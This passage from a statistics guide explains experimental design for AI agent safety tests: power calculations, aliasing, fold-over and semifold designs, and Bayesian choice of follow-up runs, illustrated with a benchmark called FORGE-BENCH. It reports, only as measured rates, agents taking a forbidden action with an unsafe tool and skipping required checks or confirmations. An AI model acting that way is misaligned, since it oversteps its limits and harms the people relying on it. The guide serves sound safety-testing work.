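where pᵢ is the failure rate in run i and the sum covers all the runs. If the rates are similar, this is about 2√(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the total number of outputs. The formula also applies to interactions. The tester should not simply insert an observed rate of zero, because the formula would then treat that run as perfectly measured.

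Now suppose that a setting raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of outputs needed on each side of the comparison is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/0.01²,

or about 2,300. The total is about 4,600 whatever the number of runs, because every run contributes to every main effect.

| Runs in the design | Outputs per run |
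|---|---|
| 8 | 579 |
| 12 | 386 |
| 16 | 290 |
| 128 | 37 |

Although the setting doubles the failure rate, an experiment with 150 outputs in each of eight runs, as in FORGE-BENCH, would have only about a 30% chance of detecting this effect.

*Dealing with Categorical Data Part 2 of 3*, a guide for test engineers, advises against pass/fail outcomes where a finer measure is practical. Agent tests may have a warning sign that occurs more often than failure. In the full FORGE-BENCH experiment, agents skipped a required check, confirmation or wait in 30.6% of trajectories, nearly twice the failure rate. But many of those lapses occurred where the unsafe tool was absent, so a setting's effect on the warning sign may differ from its effect on failures.

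#### An interaction that a full factorial would miss

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects because they are often smaller. Suppose the failure rate is 1% with neither of two settings on, 1% with either alone, and 2% with both. Turning on one setting raises the failure rate by one percentage point if the other is on and by zero if it is off. The interaction is half the difference between these effects, or 0.5 points. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 15,500 outputs in total. A full factorial experiment in three settings with 150 outputs per run produces only 1,200 and would have about a 12% chance of detecting the interaction.

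A full factorial has no aliasing, so its estimate of this interaction would be right on average. But the standard error would be 0.64 points, so the tester would usually report no significant interaction between two settings that together double the failure rate. Analysing the data in log-odds would not help, since three of the cells would still contain only about three failures each and the fourth about six. Keeping a known necessary factor switched on would help, because the tester would no longer collect outputs from runs that cannot fail.

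Even a large ratio between two failure rates can be inconclusive when failures are rare. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with added orchestration and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference of 6.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7, and the paper rightly treats the effect as a hypothesis to test.

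### One text for each level

The calculations so far treat each level of a setting as well defined, but a level such as "strict system prompt" has to be written in particular words. If the tester writes one strict prompt and one neutral prompt, every other difference between the two texts, such as length, tone or an unfortunate phrase, has the same column of signs as strictness. The effect of the wording is therefore fully aliased with the effect of the level, and collecting more outputs will not separate them.

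Lumen-bench used one ethical and one neutral prompt, each translated into five languages. The ethical version adds instructions to evaluate requests carefully, refuse harmful ones and explain why, and it adds the words "when appropriate" to the closing sentence. Bonás and colleagues therefore say that their odds ratio measures the whole contrast between the prompts rather than the effect of any one sentence. A different ethical prompt might have had a much larger or smaller effect.

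Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a judge's prompt can matter. A *judge* is a language model that classifies other models' responses as harmful or harmless. Zhang varied whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or as a whole, and whether its prompt gave it an expert identity. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, for a total of 12 prompts. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied every prompt to the same responses from six models to 400 requests.

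The table gives the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful when its prompt gave it an expert identity.

| Wording | Claim by claim | As a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 37.4% |

On average, judging responses as a whole raised the rate by 9.2 points. A tester with only one text of each kind would have obtained one of nine differences, ranging from −10.3 to +24.1 points. Two of the nine have the wrong sign. With 400 requests, many of these differences would look statistically significant, including −10.3.

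Zhang measures variation by the *swing*, the highest harmful rate minus the lowest. Across all 12 prompts, the swing averaged 13.4 points over the six models. Across the three wordings of each model's most variable combination, it averaged 10.8 points. Because ranges do not add, the difference between these figures does not measure the effect of the two deliberate factors. The average rates are a better guide. Judging as a whole gave a harmful rate of 13.6%, against 10.7% for judging claim by claim, and a neutral prompt gave 12.9%, against 11.4% with an expert identity. Both differences are much smaller than the swings from rewording.

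The problem varies in severity. The harmful rate for requests about copyright swung by 39.6 points, probably because people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful. No other category swung by more than 5.4 points, and GPT-4.1's overall rate moved by only 2.1. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the wordings give different results but not which wording is most accurate. FORGE-BENCH avoids this variation in its main results by identifying failures with a fixed rule instead of a judge.

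### Several texts for each level

To separate a level from its wording, the tester can write several texts for each level. Let σ be the standard deviation of the failure rate between wordings of the same level, m the number of wordings per level, and N the total number of outputs, divided evenly. The variance of the estimated effect is then about

2σ²/m + 4p(1 − p)/N.

More outputs shrink only the second term; reducing the first requires more wordings. For DeepSeek V3 in Zhang's data, σ is about 9 points, so the first term alone gives a standard error of 12.7 points with one wording per level, 7.3 with three and 4.0 with ten. With one wording per level, the tester cannot estimate σ, and the usual standard error therefore omits this uncertainty.

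Matching the prompt wordings can reduce the variation. In Zhang's study, the third wording gave DeepSeek V3 its highest harmful rate in all four combinations, perhaps because the third versions shared some phrases. Comparing only wordings with the same number in the table gives differences of 13.7, 9.7 and 4.1 points, all with the same sign. A tester could match wordings deliberately by writing several base prompts and making a strict and a neutral version of each, changing as little else as possible.

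Berrington de González and Cox discuss the same problem in medical trials, where a treatment's effect may vary between hospitals for unknown reasons. They suggest trying to explain the variation and, if that fails, treating it as random, which usually widens the interval for the average effect. With only a few hospitals, the estimate of this variation is fragile, and they think it may be wiser to list each hospital's result separately. Three wordings per level is also a small number, so a tester should publish the failure rate for each wording.

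A tester can use extra wordings without collecting extra outputs. With 150 outputs per run, the tester can take 50 from each of three wordings. Every run at a given level should include all the wordings for that level. If the tester used the first wording only with the unsafe tool present and the second only without it, the wording would be aliased with the tool.

Each text must also represent the intended level. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when users disclose symptoms of depression or anxiety. They wrote five paraphrases for each of 42 symptoms at four levels of severity. A second team member with training in psychology checked that each one kept the original symptom and severity.

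Gupta and Tanwisuth crossed eight kinds of safety instruction, such as refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, with three levels of clarity. They wrote three wordings of each combination, for a total of 72 system prompts. Across 13 models, clearer prompts made models refuse more readily but did not reliably improve how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Each level of clarity had 24 prompts, so a single odd phrase is unlikely to explain this result. However, the statistical tests average over the three wordings in each condition, so they don't measure the effect of wording.

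Using several wordings also doesn't remove a difference that they all share. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the vague prompts are single short sentences, while the clearest ones contain two or three longer sentences that also tell the model what to do in doubtful cases, so length is still aliased with clarity. Separating the two would require varying length independently of clarity, for example by adding neutral text to some of the vague prompts.

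## Fold-over designs

To separate aliased effects, the tester has to run combinations that the original design left out. The tester can choose them with a *fold-over*, which repeats the first set of runs with the levels of some or all settings reversed.

### Reversing every setting

A full fold-over reverses every on/off setting. For the FORGE-BENCH half with PDO = +1, this gives four pairs of runs.

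| First set: settings on | Failure rate | Second set: settings on | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 8.7% | P, D | 0% |
| D | 0% | P, O | 10.0% |
| P | 0% | D, O | 49.3% |
| P, D, O | 60.7% | none | 0% |

The second set is the other half of the experiment. The first set estimates P + D×O as 26.0 points, and the second estimates P − D×O as −19.7. Averaging the two estimates cancels the interaction, and taking half their difference cancels the main effect. From the unrounded rates, this gives

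P = ½(26.0 − 19.7) = 3.2 points,

D×O = ½(26.0 + 19.7) = 22.8 points.

These are the values from the full experiment, because with three settings the fold-over completes it. With more settings, a fold-over still leaves out most combinations, and its effect on the aliases depends on the defining relation. Reversing every sign in a run multiplies a product of k signs by (−1)^k. A product of three factors that was +1 throughout the first set is therefore −1 throughout the second, so it is not constant across the combined design and drops out of the defining relation. All products of odd length drop out in the same way, while those of even length stay. If the first design had resolution III, the shortest product that can remain has four factors, so the combined design has at least resolution IV.

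The earlier plan for seven settings in eight runs has 15 constant products: seven with three factors, seven with four, and one with all seven. After a full fold-over, only the seven with four factors remain constant. If the four added settings made no difference and the failure rates otherwise matched FORGE-BENCH, the 16 runs would give 3.2 points for pressure and 22.8 for the sum D×O + R×M + W×C. The tester would know that pressure was not the main problem, but not which of the three pairs was. Under the heredity principle, D×O would be the most likely, since D and O have large main effects and the other four settings have none.

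Box and Hunter describe a chemical plant in this position. Filtration took far too long, and the engineers tested seven possible remedies in eight runs. Three appeared to shorten it: adding caustic soda more slowly (−22.8 minutes), a higher temperature (−16.6) and water from a well instead of the town supply (−10.9). After eight more runs with every level reversed, the temperature effect shrank to −0.4, while a sum of three interactions came to −16.2. One of these was between the water source and the rate of adding caustic soda. Either of the other two would have explained the results equally well, so the engineers tried the plant with only the well water and the slower addition of caustic soda. Filtration times fell to about 40 minutes without a higher temperature.

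### Reversing one setting

The tester can also reverse only one setting, say O. Only the products that contain O then drop out. Every remaining product has at least three factors and does not contain O, so multiplying O by any of these products gives an interaction of four or more factors. Multiplying D×O by a remaining product can cancel D but not O, which leaves at least three factors. A fold-over on O therefore separates the main effect of O, and all its two-factor interactions, from every other main effect and two-factor interaction.

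Both kinds of fold-over add eight runs to the plan for seven settings, but they are used to answer different questions. If we ignore interactions of three or more settings, the 16 runs estimate the following.

| Effect of interest | Full fold-over | Fold-over on O only |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | O |
| P | P | P + R×M + W×C |
| D | D | D + R×W + M×C |
| D×O | D×O + R×M + W×C | D×O |

The full fold-over is better when the tester has no particular suspect and wants a reliable ranking of all seven settings. If one setting already stands out and the tester wants to know what it combines with, reversing only that setting is better. With the FORGE-BENCH rates, O has the largest estimate in the first eight runs (34.7 points, against 26.0 for P and for D). Reversing O alone would let the tester attribute the 22.8-point interaction to D and O without relying on heredity.

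Because O is a necessary factor, though, half of the runs in either version cannot fail. In the full version, the other main effects are also less free of aliasing than they appear in the table. The estimate for P contains R×O×W, which equals R×W when O is necessary. Leaving O on in all 16 runs and reversing the settings of the other six factors avoids both problems. The main effects of those six factors are then not aliased with any two-factor interactions among them.

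Reversing different combinations of signs can produce the same runs. Box and Hunter count 128 ways to choose which of the seven signs to reverse, but these produce only 16 distinct sets of runs. For example, reversing P alone gives the same eight runs as reversing O, M and C together. With three settings in four runs, reversing any one of them gives the same runs as reversing all three.

### When a full fold-over adds nothing

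Suppose a tester adds retrieval to the three FORGE-BENCH settings and runs eight of the 16 combinations, with R = P×D×O. The only product that is constant across the runs is PDOR, which equals +1. Reversing all four settings in any run leaves this product at +1, so the reversed run is already in the design. For example, the run with everything off becomes the run with everything on. A full fold-over would therefore give the tester twice as many outputs from the same eight combinations, and every alias would remain.

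The same happens in any resolution IV design whose constant products all have even length. If some have five factors, the reversed runs are new, but the four-factor products stay constant, so two-factor interactions remain aliased with one another. *Foldover*, a help page from the statistics software company Stat-Ease, therefore advises against reversing all factors at resolution IV and recommends reversing one factor from an aliased interaction.

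Nguyen, Pham and Vuong (2021), in *Constructing 2-level Orthogonal Minimally Aliased Screening Designs from Hadamard Matrices*, discuss a design of this kind from an injection-moulding experiment. It has eight factors in 16 runs and is itself a folded-over eight-run design. Its 28 two-factor interactions fall into seven groups of four, and each group shares one estimate. A second complete fold-over would separate none of them. Repeating the 16 runs with the levels of one factor reversed would allow one interaction from each group to be estimated separately, leaving seven groups of three.

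### Half a fold-over

*Semifolding* adds only half of the reversed runs. The tester selects half of the first set, usually the runs in which one setting has a particular level, and repeats them with one or more settings reversed.

In the first half of FORGE-BENCH, two runs have pressure on. Repeating both with pressure off adds the run with everything off (0%) and the run with D and O but not P (49.3%), for six runs in total. The tester can then compare pressure on and off while the other two settings stay fixed, first with both off and then with both on. The differences are 0 and 11.3 points. Their average, 5.7, replaces the earlier estimate of 26.0 and is close to the 3.2 from the full experiment. With 150 independent trajectories per run, the new estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

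Some effects remain aliased:

- The 5.7 points are the sum of the main effect of P (3.2) and the three-factor interaction P×D×O (2.5).
- P×D and P×O also appear only as a sum.
- The estimate of D×O, 20.3 points, comes from the four runs without pressure, so it is D×O minus P×D×O.

The tester could instead reverse pressure in the two runs that have the unsafe tool. This adds P with O (10.0%) and D with O (49.3%), which completes the four combinations of pressure and limits with the tool present. Across these four runs, pressure adds 6.3 points on average and degraded limits add 45.7. This choice is better for a failure that requires the tool, because both new runs can fail.

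Stat-Ease's *How to de-alias a foldover to reveal the true two-factor interactions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a welding experiment with nine factors in 20 runs. An apparent interaction between factors A and B was aliased with eight others. The recommended semifold reverses A in ten new runs and holds another factor, edge preparation, at the level that had given stronger welds. The resulting 30 runs separate all of A's two-factor interactions from the others, whereas a small resolution V design would have needed 46 runs from the start.

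A semifold often provides nearly as much information as a full fold-over. According to *On the Use of Semi-folding in Regular Blocked Two-level Factorial Designs*, Mee and Peralta found in 2000 that a full fold-over of n runs generally adds fewer than n/2 new estimates of two-factor interactions, and that a well-chosen semifold generally adds as many. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that an experimenter can also plan such a three-quarter design from the beginning, which saves a quarter of the runs. The estimates are less precise, because not every run contributes to every estimate.

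### Folding a Plackett-Burman design

A full fold-over also works for designs with partial aliasing. In the 12-run Plackett-Burman design, each main effect estimate includes a third of every interaction between two other factors. Reversing all the signs changes the sign of these contributions relative to the main effect, so they cancel over the 24 runs. The table, in percentage points, extends the earlier calculation, which put P, D and O in the first three columns and filled the other eight with inert settings.

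| Setting | Full experiment | 12 runs | 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 32.2 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| D | 22.8 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| P | 3.2 | −4.4 | 3.2 |
| Eight inert settings | 0 | between 4.9 and 8.7 in size | 0.8 in size |

The remaining 0.8 is one third of the three-factor interaction P×D×O. With 150 independent trajectories per run, the standard error is about 1.0 point, so the inert settings would show no clear effect, and pressure would probably stand out from them.

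The improvement is greater for a failure that occurs only when P, D and O are all on. In the 12-run design, only one run fails, and ten groups of three settings explain this equally well. The folded design contains every combination of any three settings three times, so three runs fail, and only P, D and O are on in all three of them. If the failure rate in those runs is 60.7%, the main effects of P, D and O are 15.2 points each, while those of the inert settings are 5.1 points in size.

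Diamond (1991) examined what this design can show about two-factor interactions in *A Re-Examination of a Foldover Design*. The design holds up to 12 factors, which have 66 two-factor interactions, and any two interactions with no factor in common still overlap by a third. With 12 settings and the FORGE-BENCH rates, D×O would therefore contribute 7.6 points to the estimate of each of the 45 interactions among the other ten. But if the main effects identify the active factors and there are no more than five, the tester can estimate every two-factor interaction among them, provided the other interactions are negligible. These estimates are about 62% as efficient as in a fully balanced 24-run design when there are five active factors, and 89% as efficient when there are four.

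Diamond tested this on matching results from a full factorial experiment on a chemical reactor, in which three of five factors were active. None of the estimated main effects stood out in the 12-run design, but after the fold-over, those of the three active factors did. The method relies on heredity, though, and with five active factors the design cannot be used to check for interactions between them and one of the inactive factors.

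Folded designs also make unused columns more useful for estimating noise. Subtracting each reversed run's result from the original's cancels all two-factor interactions, because the product of two signs does not change when both reverse. No two-factor interaction can therefore inflate the estimates from the unused columns, as one did in the casting experiment. Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025) use this property in *Powerful Foldover Designs* to estimate noise before deciding which interactions to include in the model. In their simulations, the new designs did at least as well as traditional ones when effect sparsity and hierarchy held, and significantly better when those assumptions failed. This is encouraging for safety tests, where hierarchy often looks doubtful, but the simulations used continuous outcomes with normally distributed noise.

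### Designs with fold-over pairs built in

A tester who expects to need a fold-over can plan it from the start. Jones and Nachtsheim do this in *A Class of Three-Level Designs for Definitive Screening* for factors with three levels (low, middle and high). Their *definitive screening design* for m factors has m pairs of opposite runs, plus one run with every factor at its middle level. In each pair, one factor stays at its middle level while the others take their extremes. The design therefore has 2m + 1 runs, or 13 for six factors.

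The pairing prevents main effects from being aliased with two-factor interactions, as in any full fold-over. The middle level also lets the experiment detect curvature, such as a failure rate that peaks at a moderate value of a setting. No two-factor interaction is completely aliased with another, although some are heavily partially aliased. The standard errors of the main effects are 5% to 15% larger than in the best two-level designs of similar size. Curvature is harder to detect, with a power of only about 24% to 32% when its coefficient equals the noise in one run.

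These designs suit quantities such as the sampling temperature, the number of retrieved documents or the turn at which the software summarises the history, but not a deletion tool, which is either available or not. Jones and Nachtsheim left two-level categorical factors to later work, and extensions now allow some of them. A tester could replace the middle level with "on" in one run of the pair and "off" in the other. The runs would still be opposites, so main effects would not be aliased with two-factor interactions, but the estimates of the main effects might be correlated with one another, and curvature would have no meaning for the two-level factor.

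If most settings are on/off, a folded two-level design is the more natural choice. Nguyen and colleagues instead offer a catalogue of two-level designs, most of which have no completely aliased effects. They conclude that follow-up runs to separate such effects become unnecessary. That seems too optimistic for a safety test, because an analyst still needs effect sparsity to separate partially aliased effects.

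### If the model changes between the two sets

A tester who decides on a fold-over after seeing the first results has to run the second set later. If the provider updates the model between the two sets, the first set uses the old version and the second uses the new one. In FORGE-BENCH, PDO = +1 throughout the first set and −1 throughout the second, so such an update would be aliased with the three-factor interaction. The average failure rate is 17.3% in the first set and 14.8% in the second. The difference of 2.5 points is P×D×O plus any effect of an update.

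Changing every failure rate by the same number of points would not affect the other six estimates, but the update cannot do this because runs without the unsafe tool stay at zero. Suppose the update halves every failure rate. The second set then has 5.0% for P with O and 24.7% for D with O, and its estimate for pressure is −9.8. Averaging this with 26.0 gives a main effect of 8.1 points, although the true value is 3.2 for the old model and 1.6 for the new one. The update reduces the D×O interaction, so it no longer cancels when the two sets are averaged. Experimenters usually assume that such batch effects do not interact with the factors, but Box and Hunter warn that "unchecked assumptions are never safe in an applied subject".

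The best protection is to use a fixed, dated version of the model rather than a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. The same applies to any model that acts as a judge or simulates the environment. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can rerun the first set of runs on the new one, which often takes little work when the configurations already exist.

A tester who cannot rule out a change between batches should repeat some runs from the first batch alongside the second. The repeated runs need to have failures, because a tester cannot detect an update from a run that cannot fail. They also need enough outputs. With 150 trajectories each time, a change must be about 16 points or more for repeating the all-on run to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Repeating one run with a high failure rate and one with a lower rate is safer, since a change may affect them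 differently, as it did in the two experiments of Wang and colleagues.

Ying and colleagues combined batches in their test of context summaries. The failure rate was 87% for summaries without the limits, in 100 trajectories they had already collected for an earlier study, and zero for summaries with the limits, in 100 new trajectories. The type of summary is therefore aliased with the batch. An update between the batches is unlikely to have removed nearly all failures, and a few repeats of the first condition would have ruled it out. The same comparison would be unconvincing for a gap of five points.

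The analyst can also include a batch term, a column that is +1 for the first set and −1 for the second. This removes a uniform shift from the noise estimate, but it uses up the column for P×D×O and cannot correct for an update that interacts with the settings. In larger designs, experimenters sometimes use this column for an extra factor. Box and Hunter add an eighth factor to the folded plan for seven this way, and the twelfth factor in Diamond's design uses the same column. If the two sets run at different times, that factor is completely aliased with whatever changed between them.

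A tester who plans the fold-over from the start can avoid most of the problem by running each combination immediately before or after its opposite. Main effects depend only on the differences within these pairs, so a uniform shift between pairs cancels. Box and Hunter give an example with four factors in four such pairs. The shifts are then mixed into the estimates of two-factor interactions, so this order suits a first ranking of the settings better than a search for dangerous combinations.

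## Choosing a few follow-up runs

A fold-over adds a whole block of runs, whatever the first results were. A tester who looks at those results first often needs fewer runs. The tester lists the explanations that still fit the results, then finds a run whose outcome would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

### Five explanations for four results

Suppose a tester has run only the half of FORGE-BENCH with PDO = +1. The failure rate was 0% with pressure alone, 0% with degraded limits alone, 8.7% with the unsafe tool alone and 60.7% with all three. At least five explanations fit these results exactly. In one, each setting adds a fixed amount. In the other four, the tool adds 8.7 points by itself and a combination of settings adds the remaining 52.0, with a different combination in each explanation. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the four untested runs.

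| Explanation | None on | P, D | P, O | D, O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three additive effects | −26.0% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| D and O together | 0% | 0% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| P and O together | 0% | 0% | 60.7% | 8.7% |
| P and D together | 0% | 52.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| All three together | 0% | 0% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Actual rate | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 49.3% |

If effects add up in percentage points, the additive explanation predicts a negative failure rate with every factor off, so the tester can reject it without another run. But if they add up in log-odds, with the correction (y + 0.5)/(n + 1) applied to each rate, the predicted failure rates are 0.1%, 1.3%, 28% and 28%. These are all possible, so the tester needs new data to reject the log-odds version.

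The run with everything off is the least useful, because the expected failure rate is 0% under all four conjunctions. Each of the other three runs tests one pair of settings. For example, the run with D and O should fail about 61% of the time if that pair is responsible, and about 9% of the time under the other three conjunctions.

Which run to try first depends on what the tester already believes. The run with P and D is unlikely to be informative, because an agent without the tool cannot take the forbidden action. If missing limits seem a likelier cause than urgent wording, the run with D and O is the best choice. Its actual failure rate was 49.3%, far above 8.7%. That rate is also 11.3 points below 60.7%, a gap of about two standard errors, so pressure may contribute too, but this one run is enough to identify the main cause.

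To be sure of distinguishing all the explanations in the table, the tester needs three runs: P with D, P with O, and D with O. With any two of them, more than one explanation could still fit the results. For instance, if D with O and P with O both failed at 8.7%, the cause could be P with D or all three together. A tester who knows that the tool is necessary can treat those two explanations as the same, so two runs are enough.

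These runs can also be small. To tell a 60.7% failure rate from one of 8.7%, a tester could sample 20 independent trajectories and choose the higher rate if at least six fail. This rule would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case. Telling 60.7% from the 28% or 34.7% expected under the additive explanations takes more trajectories.

### A criterion for follow-up runs

Meyer, Steinberg and Box turned this kind of reasoning into a general criterion in 1996. Barrios Zamudio (2023), in *Using the BsMD Package for Bayesian Screening and Model Discrimination*, works through their examples with software that implements it. The procedure has four steps:

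1. List the possible models. Each model is a set of active factors, with their main effects and their interactions up to a chosen order. If π is the probability that any one factor is active, a model with f of the k factors has a prior probability of π^f (1 − π)^(k−f). A small π expresses factor sparsity.
2. Use the first results to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. This step also requires a prior for the size of the effects, which is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of γ times the noise.
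3. For each possible set of new runs, work out what every model predicts and how far apart the predictions are.
4. Choose the set with the greatest average separation.

The average separation is called MD, for model discrimination:

MD = Σ P(Mᵢ | y) P(Mⱼ | y) I(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs i ≠ j,

where P(Mᵢ | y) is the probability of model i after the first results y, and pᵢ is the distribution that model i predicts for the new results. The separation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

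I(pᵢ, pⱼ) = ∫ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/pⱼ),

which measures how strongly the new results would favour model i over model j, on average, if model i were true. A pair of models contributes a lot only if both are still plausible and they predict clearly different results.

For normally distributed outcomes the integral has a closed form. Consonni and Deldossi (2014), in *Objective Bayesian Model Discrimination in Follow-up Experimental Designs*, give a version that amounts to

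I(pᵢ, pⱼ) = ½ [tr(Vⱼ⁻¹Vᵢ) + (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)′Vⱼ⁻¹(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)/sᵢ² − n*].

Here ŷᵢ is the vector of model i's predictions for the n* new runs, Vᵢ describes their uncertainty relative to the noise, and sᵢ² is the residual variance under model i. The middle term usually matters most, and it is large when two models' predictions differ by much more than the noise.

The definition of MD still applies to failure rates, but the formula is different. For a single output, the divergence between predicted failure rates p and q is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The table below applies this formula to the four conjunctions in FORGE-BENCH, treating the predicted rates as known and replacing predictions of 0% with 0.33% to avoid dividing by zero. In the first column of results, each explanation has a probability of 25%. In the second, D with O has 50%, all three together have 25%, P with O has 20% and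 P with D has 5%.

| Candidate run | MD per output, equal probabilities | MD per output, D with O favoured |
|---|---|---|
| D, O | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| P, O | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| P, D | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| None on | 0 | 0 |

If all the explanations are given equal probability, the criterion selects the run with P and D. The other explanations predict almost no failures in that run, so even one or two would be strong evidence that P and D are responsible. But a tester who knows that the agent needs the tool has to include that knowledge in the probabilities, by giving the P and D explanation very little weight. The criterion would then select the run with D and O.

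It also compares only the models on the list. If the true cause is something else, such as a mismatch between two settings, the best run for separating the listed models may provide little evidence about it. The main sign of a missing cause is then a result that none of the listed models predicted.

### The injection-moulding experiment

The best-known example is an experiment on the shrinkage of injection-moulded parts, which tested eight factors, A to H, in 16 runs at resolution IV. (These letters, too, are unrelated to FORGE-BENCH.) In the data that Barrios Zamudio reproduces, the main effect of C is 5.5 and that of E is −3.8. A third large estimate, 4.6, is the sum of four aliased interactions: A×E, C×H, B×F and D×G. Under heredity, the last two are less likely because none of their factors has a large main effect. This leaves A, C, E and H as the factors that may be active.

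The 16 runs test only eight combinations of these four factors, each twice, and all have ACEH = +1. Any three of the factors form a full factorial, so the four models that each contain three factors and all their interactions fit equally well. If A, C and H are the active factors, for example, the apparent effect of E is really the A×C×H interaction. With π = 0.25 and γ = 2, each three-factor model has a probability of 23.6%, and the model with all four factors has a probability of 5.7%.

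Repeating an old combination would not help much, since the three-factor models all predict the same result for it. They disagree about the eight combinations the experimenters left out. In the best set of four follow-up runs, two have only H on, one has C, E and H on, and one has A, C and H on. Each prediction below is the average of the earlier runs that match on the three active factors. The Bayesian predictions would be slightly closer to the overall mean.

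| Factors on in the new run | If A, C, E are active | If A, C, H are active | If C, E, H are active | If A, E, H are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 21.1 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 27.5 |
| C, E, H | 17.3 | 27.5 | 23.3 | 14.5 |
| A, C, H | 21.9 | 23.3 | 27.5 | 16.1 |

Two runs with the same settings usually differed by about one unit or less, so most of these gaps are easy to detect.

The data set contains four extra runs, but not the set that the criterion selects. Two of them repeated old combinations of A, C, E and H. The other two tested new combinations, and their results supported different sets of active factors. With only H on, shrinkage was 19.7, closest to the prediction with A, C and E active. With A, E and H on, it was 13.6, closest to the 14.5 predicted with C, E and H active. An analysis of all 20 runs gives A, C and E a probability of 67%, C, E and H 19%, and all four factors 9%,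 so the extra runs narrowed the choice but did not settle it. A better choice of runs might have settled it, but the data can't show this because they include only one of the three combinations that the criterion selects.

#### How much the prior matters

Consonni and Deldossi reanalysed the first 16 runs with a prior they call objective because the user doesn't have to choose π or γ. The prior treats π as unknown, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that all four factors are active then rises from about 5% to about half. Much of this change comes from the prior over models. With π = 0.25, each three-factor model starts out three times as probable as the four-factor model. Under the objective prior, the four-factor model starts out four times as probable as each three-factor model, so this prior isn't neutral between them either.

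The choice of follow-up runs also depends on the prior. There are 3,876 ways to choose four runs from the 16 combinations, allowing repeats. The best sets under the two priors share only two runs when interactions can involve up to three factors, and three runs when they can involve only two. Under each prior, the five best sets contain only combinations that the first experiment left out. The tester can be fairly confident about avoiding old combinations, but should try a few reasonable priors before relying on a particular set of new ones.

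A second example in Barrios Zamudio can be checked against known results, because the experimenters had run all 32 combinations of five factors in a chemical reactor. The analysis starts with eight of these runs and treats the rest as unknown. At that point, each factor's probability of being active is at most 38%. After four follow-up runs chosen by the criterion, the probabilities are 94% for B, 87% for D, 65% for E, and at most 20% for the other two. A full fold-over would have taken eight more runs instead of four.

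Choosing the four runs one at a time, with a new analysis after each, gave 94% for B, 92% for D and 47% for E. This left more doubt about E than choosing the runs together, even though it uses more information. The comparison comes from only one data set, and the analyses used different values of γ. In a language model test, running one combination at a time takes little extra effort if the software can switch settings automatically, and the tester can stop as soon as the cause is clear.

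### D-optimal augmentation

Wu describes two standard textbook remedies for aliased interactions. The tester can expand the experiment to resolution V, or use an optimal design algorithm to choose enough extra runs to estimate the interactions of interest. A common choice for the second remedy is *D-optimal augmentation*. The tester lists the effects to estimate and forms a matrix X, with a column of signs for each effect and a row for each run, old or new. The algorithm then chooses the new runs that maximise the determinant of X′X, which makes the joint confidence region for the coefficients as small as possible for a given noise level. The determinant is zero if two columns of X are identical, so maximising it also removes complete aliasing among the listed effects.

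Suppose the tester has run the first half of FORGE-BENCH and wants to estimate the mean, the three main effects and D×O. Repeating one of the four old runs leaves the determinant at zero, while adding any one of the four missing runs raises it to 1,024. The four missing runs are therefore equally good by D-optimality, even though the run with everything off cannot distinguish between the conjunctions. This is because D-optimality depends on the columns of signs and not on the failure rates.

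This is a disadvantage when the tester is looking for a cause, but it means that D-optimality needs no probabilities for the models. The tester can plan the runs before seeing any results, and nobody can accuse the tester of choosing them to favour a preferred explanation. D-optimality works best when the tester already knows which effects matter and wants precise estimates of them, while the MD criterion is better for identifying those effects.

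D-optimality depends on the list of effects as much as MD depends on the list of models. If the tester lists D×O but not P×O, the algorithm chooses runs without accounting for any bias P×O may cause in the estimates.

### Conditional main effects

Wu's method for separating aliased effects without new runs relies on *conditional main effects*, such as the effect of A when B is high, written CME(A | B+). By the definitions of main effects and interactions,

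CME(A | B+) = A + A×B and CME(A | B−) = A − A×B.

If the main effect and the interaction are about equal in size, one conditional effect is close to zero and the other can replace both original effects. The method uses this to choose between aliased interactions. Two interactions may have identical columns while their conditional effects have different ones, because each conditional effect also includes a different main effect.

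FORGE-BENCH provides a good example if the tester adds retrieval (R) as a fourth setting and runs eight combinations with R = P×D×O, which aliases D×O with P×R. If retrieval makes no difference, their shared estimate is 22.8 points, the same as the main effect of D, so CME(D | O+) is 45.7 and CME(D | O−) is zero. A single effect, the harm from degraded limits when the tool is present, accounts for both estimates. Attributing the shared estimate to P×R requires a much more complicated explanation. Since pressure has a main effect of 3.2, it would have to add 26.0 points with retrieval on and remove 19.7 with it off, and the main effect of D would still need its own explanation.

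A necessary factor always produces such matching effects, so conditional effects suit failures of this kind.

In Wu's filtration example, the conditional analysis replaced A and A×D with the effect of A when D is high. It also replaced D and D×B with the effect of D when B is low. These two effects and C fit the data about as well as the original five effects and had lower p-values. One of the new effects meant that the stirring rate mattered only when the formaldehyde concentration was low.

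The strategy was developed for regular two-level designs of resolution III and IV. In 2017, Su and Wu tested it on three real experiments, all of resolution IV. It is unnecessary for non-regular designs, such as the 12-run Plackett-Burman design, because their effects are only partially aliased. For three-level designs, Wu gets a similar result by splitting each factor's effect into a linear part and a curved part.

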